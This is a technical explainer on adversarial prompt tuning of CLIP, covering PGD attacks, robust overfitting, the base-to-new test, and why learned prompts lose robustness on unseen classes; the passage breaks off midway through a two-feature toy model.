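# Robust overfitting on unseen classes in adversarial prompt tuning of CLIP

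## Adversarial training, CLIP and learned prompts

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one neural network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and a sentence describing it are mapped to nearby vectors in a shared space. A user can then sort pictures into categories by writing down the categories' names, with no further training. As with other image classifiers, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can easily make CLIP mistake a dog for a cat. Adversarial prompt tuning is a defence against such changes that requires little computation. It leaves both networks unchanged and uses deliberately altered images to learn a few vectors that replace the words around the category name.

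The defence helps on the categories in the training set, but robustness on other categories can fall as training continues. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) named this failure "robust generalization overfitting" in *Learning What Not to Learn*.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes a model misclassify it. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness per colour, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by one level, and a budget of 4/255 by up to four.

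The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the model's loss the most. Adversarial training puts this search inside the ordinary training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the trainable parameters, and ‖δ‖∞ the largest change to any single pixel value. The loss L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the defender chooses θ to minimize that maximum (the outer minimum). The worst perturbation depends on θ, which changes with every update, so the trainer has to keep making new adversarial examples.

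Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The sign of the loss gradient at each pixel value indicates whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. PGD uses only this sign and moves every value by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss. Because the budget limits each pixel separately, the loss rises most, to a first approximation, when every pixel moves as far as the step allows, including those with small gradients. The projection then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge, and a further clip keeps every pixel between black and white.

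With a budget of 4/255, a pixel that starts at level 120 must stay between 116 and 124. The step is two thirds of the budget, or about 2.7 levels. In this example, the random start puts the pixel at 121. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 123.7. A second positive gradient would take it to 126.3, so the projection returns it to 124. If the sign then changes, the third step brings it down to 121.3. Each step updates all the pixels at once, and the image after the last step is the adversarial example.

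### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture x into a vector z(x), its image embedding. For each class c the user writes a sentence from a template such as "a photo of a [class]", known as a hand-crafted prompt, and the text encoder turns the sentence into a text embedding t^c. CLIP then compares the picture with every sentence by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and converts the cosines into probabilities with a softmax:

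$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),t^{c})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(z(x),t^{k})/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies the differences between cosines. Suppose two classes have cosines of 0.28 and 0.24. At τ = 1, the first class would get a probability of 51%. At τ = 0.01, the gap of 0.04 becomes 4 in the exponent, and the first class gets 98%.

So CLIP can assign a high probability to the correct class even when its cosine is only slightly higher than that of a wrong class, and an attacker only needs to reverse that small difference. *TIMA* (2024), a paper on robust training of CLIP, measures the difference with a logit margin, defined as the cosine for the most confusing wrong class minus the cosine for the correct one. In the example the margin is −0.04, and the attack succeeds once it rises above zero.

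If all vectors have length one, the cosine of two vectors is their inner product, and class c scores higher than class k exactly when z·(t^c − t^k) is positive. For a given list of sentences, CLIP is therefore a linear classifier on the image embedding. The text encoder computes the classifier's weights from the sentences, so changing the sentences changes the boundaries between classes.

### Replacing the words with learned vectors

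The wording of the prompt affects robustness as well as accuracy. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan et al., 2024) compared six ways of filling in the text around the class name. With four strings of random letters before the name, robust accuracy (the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack) averaged 8.53% over 11 datasets. Replacing only those strings with "this is a photo of a" raised the average to 10.55%.

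Prompt tuning optimises the input to the text encoder directly instead of searching for good words. It replaces the embeddings of "a photo of a" with M trainable vectors v₁, …, v_M, followed by the ordinary word embedding of the class name. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors while the model's weights stay frozen. In *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues credit CoOp with bringing this idea to vision-language models. CoOp was designed to improve accuracy and did not address adversarial attacks. In the model that Li and colleagues used, each vector has 512 entries, so a prompt of 16 vectors has 8,192 trainable parameters, far fewer than the networks themselves.

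The vectors need not correspond to any words. Li and colleagues looked up the nearest vocabulary entry for each vector of a prompt tuned on textures and got "soil", "methodology" and "popefrancis", among others. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such lists, since nobody has established how near a word must be to a vector to count as its translation.

A learned prompt can be applied to a class that played no part in training, because all classes share the same vectors and differ only in the name at the end. After tuning a prompt on beagles and pugs, one can write "Siamese" after the same vectors, and the text encoder will return an embedding for it. Li and colleagues also tested a variant with separate vectors for each class, which cannot be applied to a new class because that class has no vectors of its own.

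The new embedding may not be good, because the training loss contains only the names of the training classes. The loss does not constrain the text encoder's output when the same vectors precede a different name.

### Adversarial prompt tuning

Li and colleagues named their own method Adversarial Prompt Tuning, or APT. Its objective is the min-max problem from above, with the prompt vectors v as the only thing that the defender may change:

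$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(x+\delta,\ t(v),\ y\big)\Big]$$

t(v) denotes the text embeddings of all training classes under the current prompt. In each iteration, the text encoder first computes these embeddings, and PGD then attacks a batch of 32 images against them in three steps. The image encoder processes the altured images, the softmax gives their class probabilities, and the gradient of the loss is backpropagated through the text encoder to update v by a small gradient descent step. (The printed pseudo-code for the attack swaps "min" and "max" in the clipping step, and would return a black image every time if followed literally.) The method reduces the number of trained parameters more than it reduces training time, since each attack step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole image encoder to compute the gradient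 at the pixels.

Updating the attacks as the prompt changes improves robustness considerably. Li and colleagues also trained a version on images attacked against the fixed text "a photo of a [class]", which can be computed once and reused. With 16 training images per class and a perturbation budget of 4/255, this version reached an average robust accuracy of 12.3%, only slightly above the 10.3% of hand-crafted prompts. Training on attacks against the latest prompt reached 20.2%. Like the fixed-text version, Zhang and colleagues' earlier design saved computation by reusing attacks. They computed a bank of adversarial image embeddings once, before tuning.

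Because the image encoder stays frozen, prompt tuning changes only the text embeddings. For a given picture and attack budget, the encoder's weights determine the set of image embeddings that an attacker can reach, and no prompt can make this set smaller. The picture is safe if the whole set lies on the correct side of every boundary, which means that z·(t^y − t^c) is positive for every reachable z and every wrong class c. Prompt tuning can only turn the boundaries so that more of these sets fall on the correct side. The loss directly measures how well this works for the training classes. The same learned vectors also turn the boundaries for other classes, by an amount that the loss does not measure.

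In the 16-image setting just described, APT raised average clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) on familiar classes from 33.0% to 51.1% and roughly doubled robust accuracy. Li and colleagues took these results from the last checkpoint, not from an earlier one at which the prompt might have transferred better. Training ran for 200 passes through the images on most datasets and 50 on ImageNet.

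They tested transfer to unfamiliar classes once, by tuning a single-vector prompt on ImageNet, with 100 images for each of its 1,000 classes, and applying it to the ten other datasets. Average robust accuracy rose from 10.4% to 12.1% and clean accuracy from 31.4% to 32.5%. Hand-crafted templates written for each dataset already reached 32.3% clean accuracy, so the gain over that baseline is only 0.2 points, though the gain in robustness remains. This setup favoured transfer, because a single vector tuned on a thousand classes has much less room to specialise than 16 vectors tuned on a few dozen.

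### Why the encoder is already robust

APT does not work on CLIP as OpenAI released it. When Li and colleagues started from an image encoder without robust training, either the learned prompt did no better than the hand-crafted one or training collapsed. They suggest that the prompt has too few trainable parameters to make up for such a vulnerable model. That may be part of the reason, but they saw the same failure with a method that discards the text encoder and trains a new linear layer on the frozen image embeddings, even though such a layer can place its boundaries anywhere. This suggests that the problem lies in the embeddings themselves, since no arrangement of boundaries will protect an image if a tiny perturbation can move its embedding almost anywhere in the space.

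The usual remedy is to start from an encoder trained with TeCoA, the text-guided contrastive adversarial training that Mao, Geng and colleagues describe in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). TeCoA changes the image encoder's weights by making adversarial examples of the training images and comparing their embeddings with the text embeddings of the classes. In the loss as *TIMA* presents it, a matching pair of image and text is labelled 1 and every other pair 0, so training pulls each attacked image's embedding towards the text embedding of its own class and away from the others. Conventional adversarial training uses numbered labels and no text, and it tends to destroy the match between images and text that lets CLIP recognise new classes.

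Mao and colleagues reported an average improvement of more than 31 points in robustness over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 datasets used only for testing. They also tried a lighter method that freezes the weights and learns an image-side prompt. Fine-tuning the weights worked better when the loss included text, and the image-side prompt worked better when it didn't. Researchers still fine-tune the encoder directly, although this takes more computing than prompt tuning. Recent examples are *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

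The robust encoder has lower clean accuracy. With the same hand-crafted prompts, Li and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 45.2% in their experiments with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 33.0% in those with 4/255. Clean accuracy cannot depend on the attack used in the test, so the difference has to come from the encoder, which must have been trained against stronger attacks for the larger budget.

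The encoder in these experiments was trained with TeCoA on the entire ImageNet training set, which also complicates any test on "unseen" classes. If some ImageNet classes are held out during prompt tuning, the encoder has still been trained on them. This is less of a problem for the other ten datasets, though many of their classes (dog breeds, for instance) overlap with ImageNet's.

### The base-to-new test

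Li and colleagues do not test their prompts on held-out classes of the same dataset. Chen and colleagues do, using a protocol from earlier work on prompt tuning. They split the classes of each dataset into two non-overlapping groups, by convention halves. They tune the prompt only on the first group, the base classes, then test it on both the base classes and the second group, the new classes. The images of both groups come from the same collection, so a change in image style is unlikely to explain a failure on the new classes.

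The classes come from eleven datasets. ImageNet and Caltech101 contain general objects, SUN397 scenes, DTD textures, EuroSAT satellite images and UCF101 human actions. The other five contain fine-grained categories of pets, cars, flowers, dishes and aircraft. Training uses 16 images per base class. If the classes are split evenly into base and unseen, that is 8,000 images for ImageNet and 80 for EuroSAT, which has ten classes.

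The test attack is much more thorough than the training attack. Training uses PGD with three steps of 2ε/3, just enough in total to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Testing uses 100 steps of ε/4 from a random start. The longer search should expose a prompt that has only learned to withstand short attacks. Even so, robust accuracy under PGD is an upper estimate. Li and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of an APT prompt trained on all available images fell from 24.8% under PGD to 19.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks.

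The test gives four scores for each method: clean and robust accuracy on the base classes, and the same two on the new classes. Chen and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, H_b, which is four divided by the sum of the reciprocals. For the TeCoA encoder with no prompt tuning at all, at a budget of 4/255, the averages over the 11 datasets are 44.51% clean and 14.62% robust on base classes, and 42.16% clean and 16.14% robust on new ones. Hence

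$$H_b=\frac{4}{\frac{1}{44.51}+\frac{1}{14.62}+\frac{1}{42.16}+\frac{1}{16.14}}\approx 22.66$$

The ordinary average of the four would be 29.36. The harmonic mean lies closer to the low scores, which here are the robust ones. Starting from these values, one extra point of robust accuracy on base classes adds about 0.6 to H_b, and one extra point of clean accuracy adds about 0.06. The published figure is the harmonic mean of the averaged scores. Averaging the 11 separate harmonic means instead would give about 21.4.

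Before any tuning, the new classes are therefore slightly easier to defend than the base classes. A tuned prompt makes CLIP less robust on the new classes if its robust accuracy there falls below 16.14%. H_b alone is not enough to detect such a drop, because a large gain on the base classes can offset it.

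## What the training curves show

In ordinary deep learning, test error usually levels off as training loss approaches zero, so people keep the last model. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that during adversarial training, robustness on test images peaked and then declined, while robustness on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their training curves, but robustness declined only on classes that weren't used to train the prompt.

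### Robust overfitting in whole networks

Rice and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training ran for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), and the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value after epochs 100 and 150. Robust error (the share of images the network gets wrong under attack) reached 43.2% on test images shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

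Clean error, the error rate on unaltered images, fell slightly from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, while attacks succeeded more often. Of the test images the network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 66% correctly under attack at the most robust checkpoint, but only 56% at the end.

The same happened on SVHN (house numbers), where robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6%, on CIFAR-100, where it rose from 71.9% to 78.6%, and on ImageNet, where it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% with a budget of 4/255. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a publicly released model. The size of that rise is uncertain because robust error had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs.

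Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and their best checkpoints were less robust than the best one under the abrupt schedule. Larger networks had lower robust error throughout, but the gap between their best and final checkpoints remained. Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, choosing the best setting of each:

| Remedy | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error of the final or selected model |
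|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking a square of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Early stopping worked best because it keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest error, and most of the alternatives barely changed that minimum. A weak penalty did not prevent the later decline in robustness, and a penalty strong enough to prevent it kept the network from fitting the data well. Extra images did lower the minimum error, but robustness then varied so much between epochs that their benefit also depended on choosing the right checkpoint.

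Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images so they could choose a checkpoint without looking at the test set. Robust error on these images closely followed robust error on the test images, and the checkpoint they selected was only 0.2 points worse than the best one.

The stopping point also affects comparisons between methods. TRADES, a newer training algorithm, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which people considered a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues stopped the standard method at its best checkpoint and got 42.3% with the same network design and attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

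Soft labels, like early stopping, are now an effective remedy for robust overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) cite a gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% when another model's soft labels supplement the usual hard labels. In their own run, robustness peaked at epoch 108 of 200. They also found that the later decline is milder with small perturbation budgets, such as 2/255.

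### The loss curves of adversarial prompt tuning

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss while tuning a prompt on Caltech101 with an attack budget of 4/255. Robust loss on the base classes fell or stayed level for both training and test images, while robust loss on the new classes rose as training continued. The difference between the loss on attacked images and the loss on clean ones stayed nearly constant for base classes and grew steadily for new classes.

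The base classes show no robust overfitting here. A prompt has far fewer trainable parameters than the networks of Rice and colleagues, so it has less scope to memorise individual images. The smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 may also help, as the findings of Wei and colleagues suggest, although the ImageNet runs of Rice and colleagues deteriorated badly at the same budget.

To test whether the effect depends on one configuration, Chen and colleagues reran APT with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and for 50 to 200 epochs. In every setting, a gap opened between robust loss on base and new classes, though its size varied, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to be the cause. The runs are weaker evidence about short training, because with 50 base classes, 16 images per class and batches of 32, even 50 epochs update the prompt 1,250 times.

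Before tuning, robust accuracy on Caltech101 with a hand-crafted prompt is higher for the new classes (54.37%) than for the base classes (49.45%), which suggests that the new classes are not simply harder.

### Three kinds of overfitting

A third failure, catastrophic overfitting, can occur when the attack used in training is too weak. To save time, some trainers replace PGD with an attack that takes a single large step. Partway through training, the network can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step one. Rice and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 with a step of 10/255 and avoided it by reducing the step to 7/255. Robust overfitting still occurred, and robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

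| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust generalization overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which robustness falls | Unseen images of the training classes | Training images as well as unseen ones | Images of classes absent from training |
| Attack that reveals it | The same attack as in training | A stronger attack than in training | A standard multi-step attack |
| Robust loss on training images | Keeps falling | Low under the training attack, high under a multi-step attack | Falls or stays level |
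| Course | Gradual, often after a drop in the learning rate | Sudden | Gradual |
| Data needed to detect it | Held-out images of the same classes | A batch of training images | Images of other classes |

The training attack for CLIP prompts is also fairly weak, using three steps where the test attack uses 100. Yet under the 100-step attack, APT's robust accuracy on base classes is almost twice that of the hand-crafted prompt. If the prompts had suffered catastrophic overfitting, the longer attack would have defeated them on base classes too.

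### Scores at the end of training

At a budget of 4/255, tuning with APT raises average robust accuracy on base classes from 14.62% with hand-crafted prompts to 27.40%, and clean accuracy from 44.51% to 58.62%. On new classes, it lowers robust accuracy from 16.14% to 10.96% and clean accuracy from 42.16% to 30.13%.

The loss curves compare a prompt with its own earlier versions, while the accuracy scores compare the final prompt with a hand-crafted one. A learned prompt could score below the hand-crafted one from the first epoch without getting worse during training. On Caltech101, the learned prompt's robust loss on new classes rises during training, and its final robust accuracy is 42.03%, compared with 54.37% for the hand-crafted prompt.

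Chen and colleagues found a similar loss with other image encoders and with the smaller budget. The table averages results for the new classes over 11 datasets in the first two rows and 10 in the others. "Share" is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, roughly the proportion of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. FARE is an encoder made robust by adversarial training without labels.

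| Encoder and budget | Hand-crafted prompt: clean / robust | Share | APT: clean / robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 42.16% / 16.14% | 38% | 30.13% / 10.96% | 36% |
| TeCoA, 1/255 | 55.57% / 41.64% | 75% | 43.97% / 31.68% | 72% |
| Larger TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.09% / 40.04% | 74% | 44.68% / 32.47% | 73% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 51.84% / 20.95% | 40% | 40.20% / 13.49% | 34% |

Under AutoAttack, APT also has lower robust accuracy on new classes than the hand-crafted prompt. Chen and colleagues report averages of 8.56% for APT and 13.18% for the hand-crafted prompt over ten datasets, excluding ImageNet. These figures are probably too low, because the clean and PGD averages printed beside them match the sum of ten scores divided by 11. If the AutoAttack averages contain the same error, the correct values are about 9.4% and 14.5%. Either way, APT's accuracy is about a third lower.

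Robustness on new classes does not always fall. Chen and colleagues ran a transfer test from ImageNet similar to Li and colleagues', but with a prompt of 16 vectors instead of one. Average robust accuracy on the other ten datasets rose from 10.85% to 11.70%, while clean accuracy fell from 33.03% to 31.45%. More than half of the robustness gain came from the pets dataset, whose dog breeds overlap with ImageNet's. Since the longer prompt also transferred, the large number of training classes probably matters more than the prompt's length.

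### How much of the fall is lost clean accuracy

In the main test, the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack rises from 33% to 47% on base classes. On new classes it falls slightly, from 38% to 36%. If that share had stayed at 38%, the drop in clean accuracy alone would have reduced robust accuracy on new classes to about 11.5%. By this calculation, lost clean accuracy accounts for about 4.6 of the 5.2-point fall in robust accuracy.

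The pattern also holds when each dataset is counted separately. Clean accuracy on new classes fell on all 11 datasets. The surviving share rose on five and fell on six, and its average across the 11 fell from 33.5% to 33.1%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust overfitting cut the share by ten percentage points while clean accuracy improved slightly.

Tuning must have reduced robustness on many images that the model had classified correctly under attack, even though the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack held steady. Images close to a class boundary should be the easiest to misclassify after a small change to the prompt, and attacks already defeat most of these. Before tuning, 26% of all new-class images were classified correctly only when not attacked, so the 12-point loss of clean accuracy could have come entirely from this group. Robust accuracy would then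 have stayed at 16%, and the share would have risen to 54%.

On EuroSAT, an extreme case, APT's clean accuracy on new classes fell from 30.85% to 11.95%, and its robust accuracy fell from 22.36% to 5.33%. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the base-to-new test for CLIP prompts, with each dataset's classes split equally. If Chen and colleagues split EuroSAT's ten classes the same way, five are new, and guessing would be right about 20% of the time. A classifier that always named the same class would then beat APT on clean accuracy, and on robust accuracy too, since no attack could change its answer.

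A score so far below chance means the prompt systematically assigns pictures to the wrong classes. Most of this failure occurs even without an attack, although the surviving share also drops, from 72% to 45%. EuroSAT contributes almost a third of the average fall in robust accuracy. Without it, the average fall on new classes would be 4.0 points instead of 5.2. EuroSAT has so few classes that confusing one pair can change its score by many points, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

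The loss gap on Caltech101 may widen partly because the model becomes more confident, so the widening alone doesn't show that robustness deteriorates beyond any loss of clean accuracy. Suppose an image has two possible classes and the temperature is 0.01, as before. If the correct class leads by 0.02 in cosine similarity without an attack and trails by 0.02 under attack, the clean loss is 0.13 and the robust loss is 2.13. If tuning then spreads the text embeddings apart and triples both differences, the clean loss falls to almost zero and the robust loss rises to 6.0. The gap triples from 2.0 to 6.0, although the model classifies both versions of the image exactly as before.

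The training loss penalizes such confident mistakes on base classes but not on new ones. The published curves would therefore look much the same whether the attack fooled the model on more new-class images or on the same images by a wider margin. Curves of clean and robust accuracy over time would help to tell these cases apart. The final scores for Caltech101 suggest that both occurred, with clean accuracy on new classes at 69.21% instead of 83.08% and the surviving share at 61% instead of 65%.

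### Prompt tuning without attacks

Much of the loss is in clean accuracy, which ordinary prompt tuning also lowers on new classes. Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp, which learns a prompt from clean images, on the same 11 datasets. They used the standard CLIP model and a prompt of four learned vectors, initialized to the embeddings of "a photo of a". CoOp raised average accuracy on base classes from 69.34% to 82.69%, but accuracy on new classes fell on every dataset, from an average of 74.22% to 63.22%.

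CoOp's 11-point drop is close to APT's 12-point drop in clean accuracy, but APT started lower, so it lost 29% of its starting accuracy while CoOp lost 15%. The attacks may not be the cause of this difference, because the experiments also used different encoders and prompt lengths. In both experiments, the damage was greatest on similar kinds of data. CoOp lost proportionally least on ImageNet, pets and Caltech101, which are among the four datasets on which APT lost the least clean accuracy.

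The hand-crafted prompts have a small advantage in these comparisons because, according to Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI tuned the template for each dataset on all of its classes, including those the test treats as new. When the possible answers included both base and new classes, CoOp averaged 65.55% accuracy and the hand-crafted prompts 65.22%, so CoOp's gain on base classes and its loss on new ones almost cancelled out.

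Zhou and colleagues blamed the fixed prompt, which training optimises only for the base classes. Their alternative, CoCoOp, uses a small additional network to compute a vector from each image and adds it to the prompt. It reached 71.69% on new classes, much better than CoOp but still below the hand-crafted prompts. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. A version of CoCoOp given the same random noise for every image did better than the original on both base and new classes, so CoCoOp's better transfer does not depend on information about the individual image.

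Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, tracked CoOp's accuracy during training. On Caltech101, accuracy on the base classes rose for the first ten epochs and then declined until epoch 50, while accuracy on the new classes fell throughout. With four training images per class and a different image encoder, CoOp averaged 58.75% on new classes across 11 datasets, compared with 69.05% for hand-crafted prompts.

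They suspected that the prompt learns generalisable features early in training and spurious ones later. To test this, they saved the prompt after every epoch and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which it moved during epochs 1 to 10 and epochs 31 to 50. On each of four datasets, the leading early and late directions were almost perpendicular, with inner products between −0.01 and −0.06. This is weak evidence, because the inner product of two random directions in the 8,192 dimensions of a 16-vector prompt typically has a magnitude of about 0.01.

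In their second, more informative experiment, they restarted training from the same point and let the prompt move only along the early directions or only along the late ones. On Caltech101 with one training image per class, accuracy on base classes rose and stayed high with the early directions. With the late directions, it rose and then fell, as in ordinary CoOp. Both restrictions leave the prompt only a few directions to move in, so the difference must come from which directions those are. But the experiment covers only base classes without attacks, and it does not identify the features involved.

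Restricting training to the early directions raised average accuracy on new classes from 58.75% to 62.30%. Ma and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the text embeddings of other class names close to their hand-crafted versions. This raised accuracy to 66.91%, still about two points below the hand-crafted prompts. The penalty needs no additional images, but in the base-to-new test it used the names of the new classes during training, so these classes were not entirely unseen.

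### Early stopping for unseen classes

Early stopping works against robust overfitting because the decline in robustness shows up on held-out images of the training classes. For a CLIP prompt, the equivalent check would use held-out images of the base classes. On Caltech101, the robust loss on those images stays level or falls while robustness on the new classes deteriorates, so the check would not detect the decline.

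In Ma and colleagues' experiments, too, the base classes can show no overfitting while accuracy on new classes is poor. They saw no overfitting on the flowers dataset or on EuroSAT and did not limit training time on either. Yet CoOp's accuracy on new classes was ten points below that of hand-crafted prompts on flowers and 30 points below on EuroSAT.

Ma and colleagues consider early stopping unrealistic for CoOp because there are too few labelled images to set some aside. A trainer could instead leave some base classes out of training and use them as stand-ins for the new ones. This would matter little on ImageNet, which has hundreds of base classes, but on EuroSAT it would remove at least one of perhaps five. The held-out sample would also be small. Five classes with 16 images each make 80 images, so a robust accuracy of 16% would have a standard error of about four points, almost as large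 as the average fall one would want to detect. Testing every checkpoint on the same images would reduce this noise, as would measuring the loss instead of counting errors.

Chen and colleagues did not test early stopping. The closest evidence is from their runs of different lengths, where the gap between base and new classes appeared even with the shortest training. Those runs do not show whether some checkpoint before epoch 50 keeps most of the gain on base classes with little harm to the new ones. A simple first test would be to save the prompt at regular intervals and measure robust accuracy on the real new classes each time. Choosing a checkpoint this way would be unfair as a method because it uses the test data, but it would show the most early stopping could achieve. If even the best of these checkpoints did worse than the hand-crafted prompt, there would be no point in developing a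 stopping rule.

A user who knows which classes are new can also take the simpler option of using the learned prompt for the base classes and the hand-crafted one for the new classes. The base-to-new test allows this because it evaluates the two groups separately. Based on the published averages, this combination would have a harmonic mean H_b of 28.7, compared with 22.47 for APT alone and 28.05 for ADAPT, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. This is less straightforward when base and new classes appear in one list, because each picture would then be scored against text embeddings from two different prompts.

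### What the curves leave open about causes

The curves show when the decline happens and which classes it affects. Together with the final scores, they rule out catastrophic overfitting and make a single bad learning rate an implausible explanation. They don't show what the prompt has learned.

A curve that rises after the best checkpoint is compatible with three explanations of robust overfitting proposed since 2020, so it cannot by itself show which is correct. Researchers have attributed such curves to noisy labels and to differences in loss between individual training images. Wei and colleagues propose instead that networks first use features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later stop using them.

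Chen and colleagues attribute the decline on new classes to shortcuts, features that help against attacks on the base classes but fail elsewhere. They say the model learns to recognise the perturbation patterns that the attack produces on those classes. Clean images lack these patterns, so this mechanism alone does not readily explain why clean accuracy on new classes falls on all 11 datasets. Shortcuts would explain that drop if the prompt also relied on clean features peculiar to the base classes. A simpler account, which gives attacks no special role, would also explain it if the learned vectors move the text embeddings of new class names to places that nothing in training controls.

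To separate these accounts, researchers could tune one prompt on clean images and another on attacked images, using the same robust encoder, starting vectors and number of updates for both. They would record clean and robust accuracy on the new classes after every epoch. If both prompts lost robustness at the same rate, learned perturbation patterns would not be needed to explain the loss. If the prompt tuned on attacked images lost more robustness at the same level of clean accuracy, something specific to adversarial training would have to explain the difference.

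## A two-feature model of the failure

Chen and colleagues illustrate their shortcut explanation with a synthetic two-feature problem in which a classifier must tell birds from everything else. Each point has a semantic coordinate, which stands for what makes something a bird, and a shortcut coordinate, which matches the label only in the training data. In the base classes, the positive points (birds) scatter around (1.5, 3) and the negative points around (−1.5, −3), with a standard deviation of 0.4. In the new classes, only the shortcut coordinate changes sign, so the positive points scatter around (1.5, −3) and the negative points around (−1.5, 3).

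Adversarial training on the base classes produced a classifier that relied mostly on the shortcut. It was highly robust on those classes but had 0% robustness on the new ones. Chen and colleagues draw the learned directions but give neither the perturbation budget nor the weights. The calculations below start from the paper's centres and spread but do not appear in it.

### Margins under attack

A linear classifier multiplies the two coordinates by weights w, adds the results, and answers "bird" if the score w·x is positive. CLIP does the same when it compares two classes, with the difference between their text embeddings in place of w. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε. The best attack on a bird lowers each coordinate that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. The lowest score the attacker can reach is therefore

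$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses this relation for logistic regression and notes its similarity to an ℓ1 penalty, which discourages large weights. At a class centre μ, the worst-case margin is w·μ − ε‖w‖₁, and the attack succeeds there once the margin falls below zero.

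| Weights (semantic, shortcut) | Score at the positive base centre | Budget at which the margin reaches zero | Robust accuracy on base classes at ε = 1 | Score at the positive new centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 3) | 11.25 | 2.5 | over 99.9% | −6.75 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 89.4% | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | over 99.9% | −3 |

At ε = 1, the attack removes two thirds of the semantic feature's distance from zero but only one third of the shortcut's. The shortcut is therefore the more robust feature on base classes, so a model trained to minimise the adversarial loss on those classes alone should rely on it. On the new positive class, the weights (1.5, 3) give a score of 2.25 − 9 = −6.75, so the model misclassifies it even without an attack.

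When each coordinate has a separate limit, the strongest attack moves both by the full ε. Moving the shortcut coordinate changes the score more because it has the larger weight. This differs from Chen and colleagues' claim that the larger weight makes attacks naturally focus on the shortcut.

A larger budget ε makes the best classifier rely more on the shortcut. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the most robust linear classifier for two Gaussian classes. For this kind of attack, its weights come from shrinking each coordinate of the class centre towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Here the semantic feature and the shortcut get weights proportional to 1.5 − ε and 3 − ε, respectively. The shortcut has twice the weight of the semantic feature at ε = 0 and four times at ε = 1. From ε = 1.5, the semantic weight is zero.

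Gradient descent should come close to this solution. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, on separable classes, adversarial training converges in direction to a classifier with the largest margin under worst-case perturbations. So poor optimisation does not cause the reliance on the shortcut, and longer training on the same data would not remove it.

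### How robustness on new classes declines

The model also reproduces the general shape of the Caltech101 loss curves. Suppose training starts from the semantic classifier and gradually adds a weight s on the shortcut, so that w = (1, s). The worst-case margins at the positive centres are then

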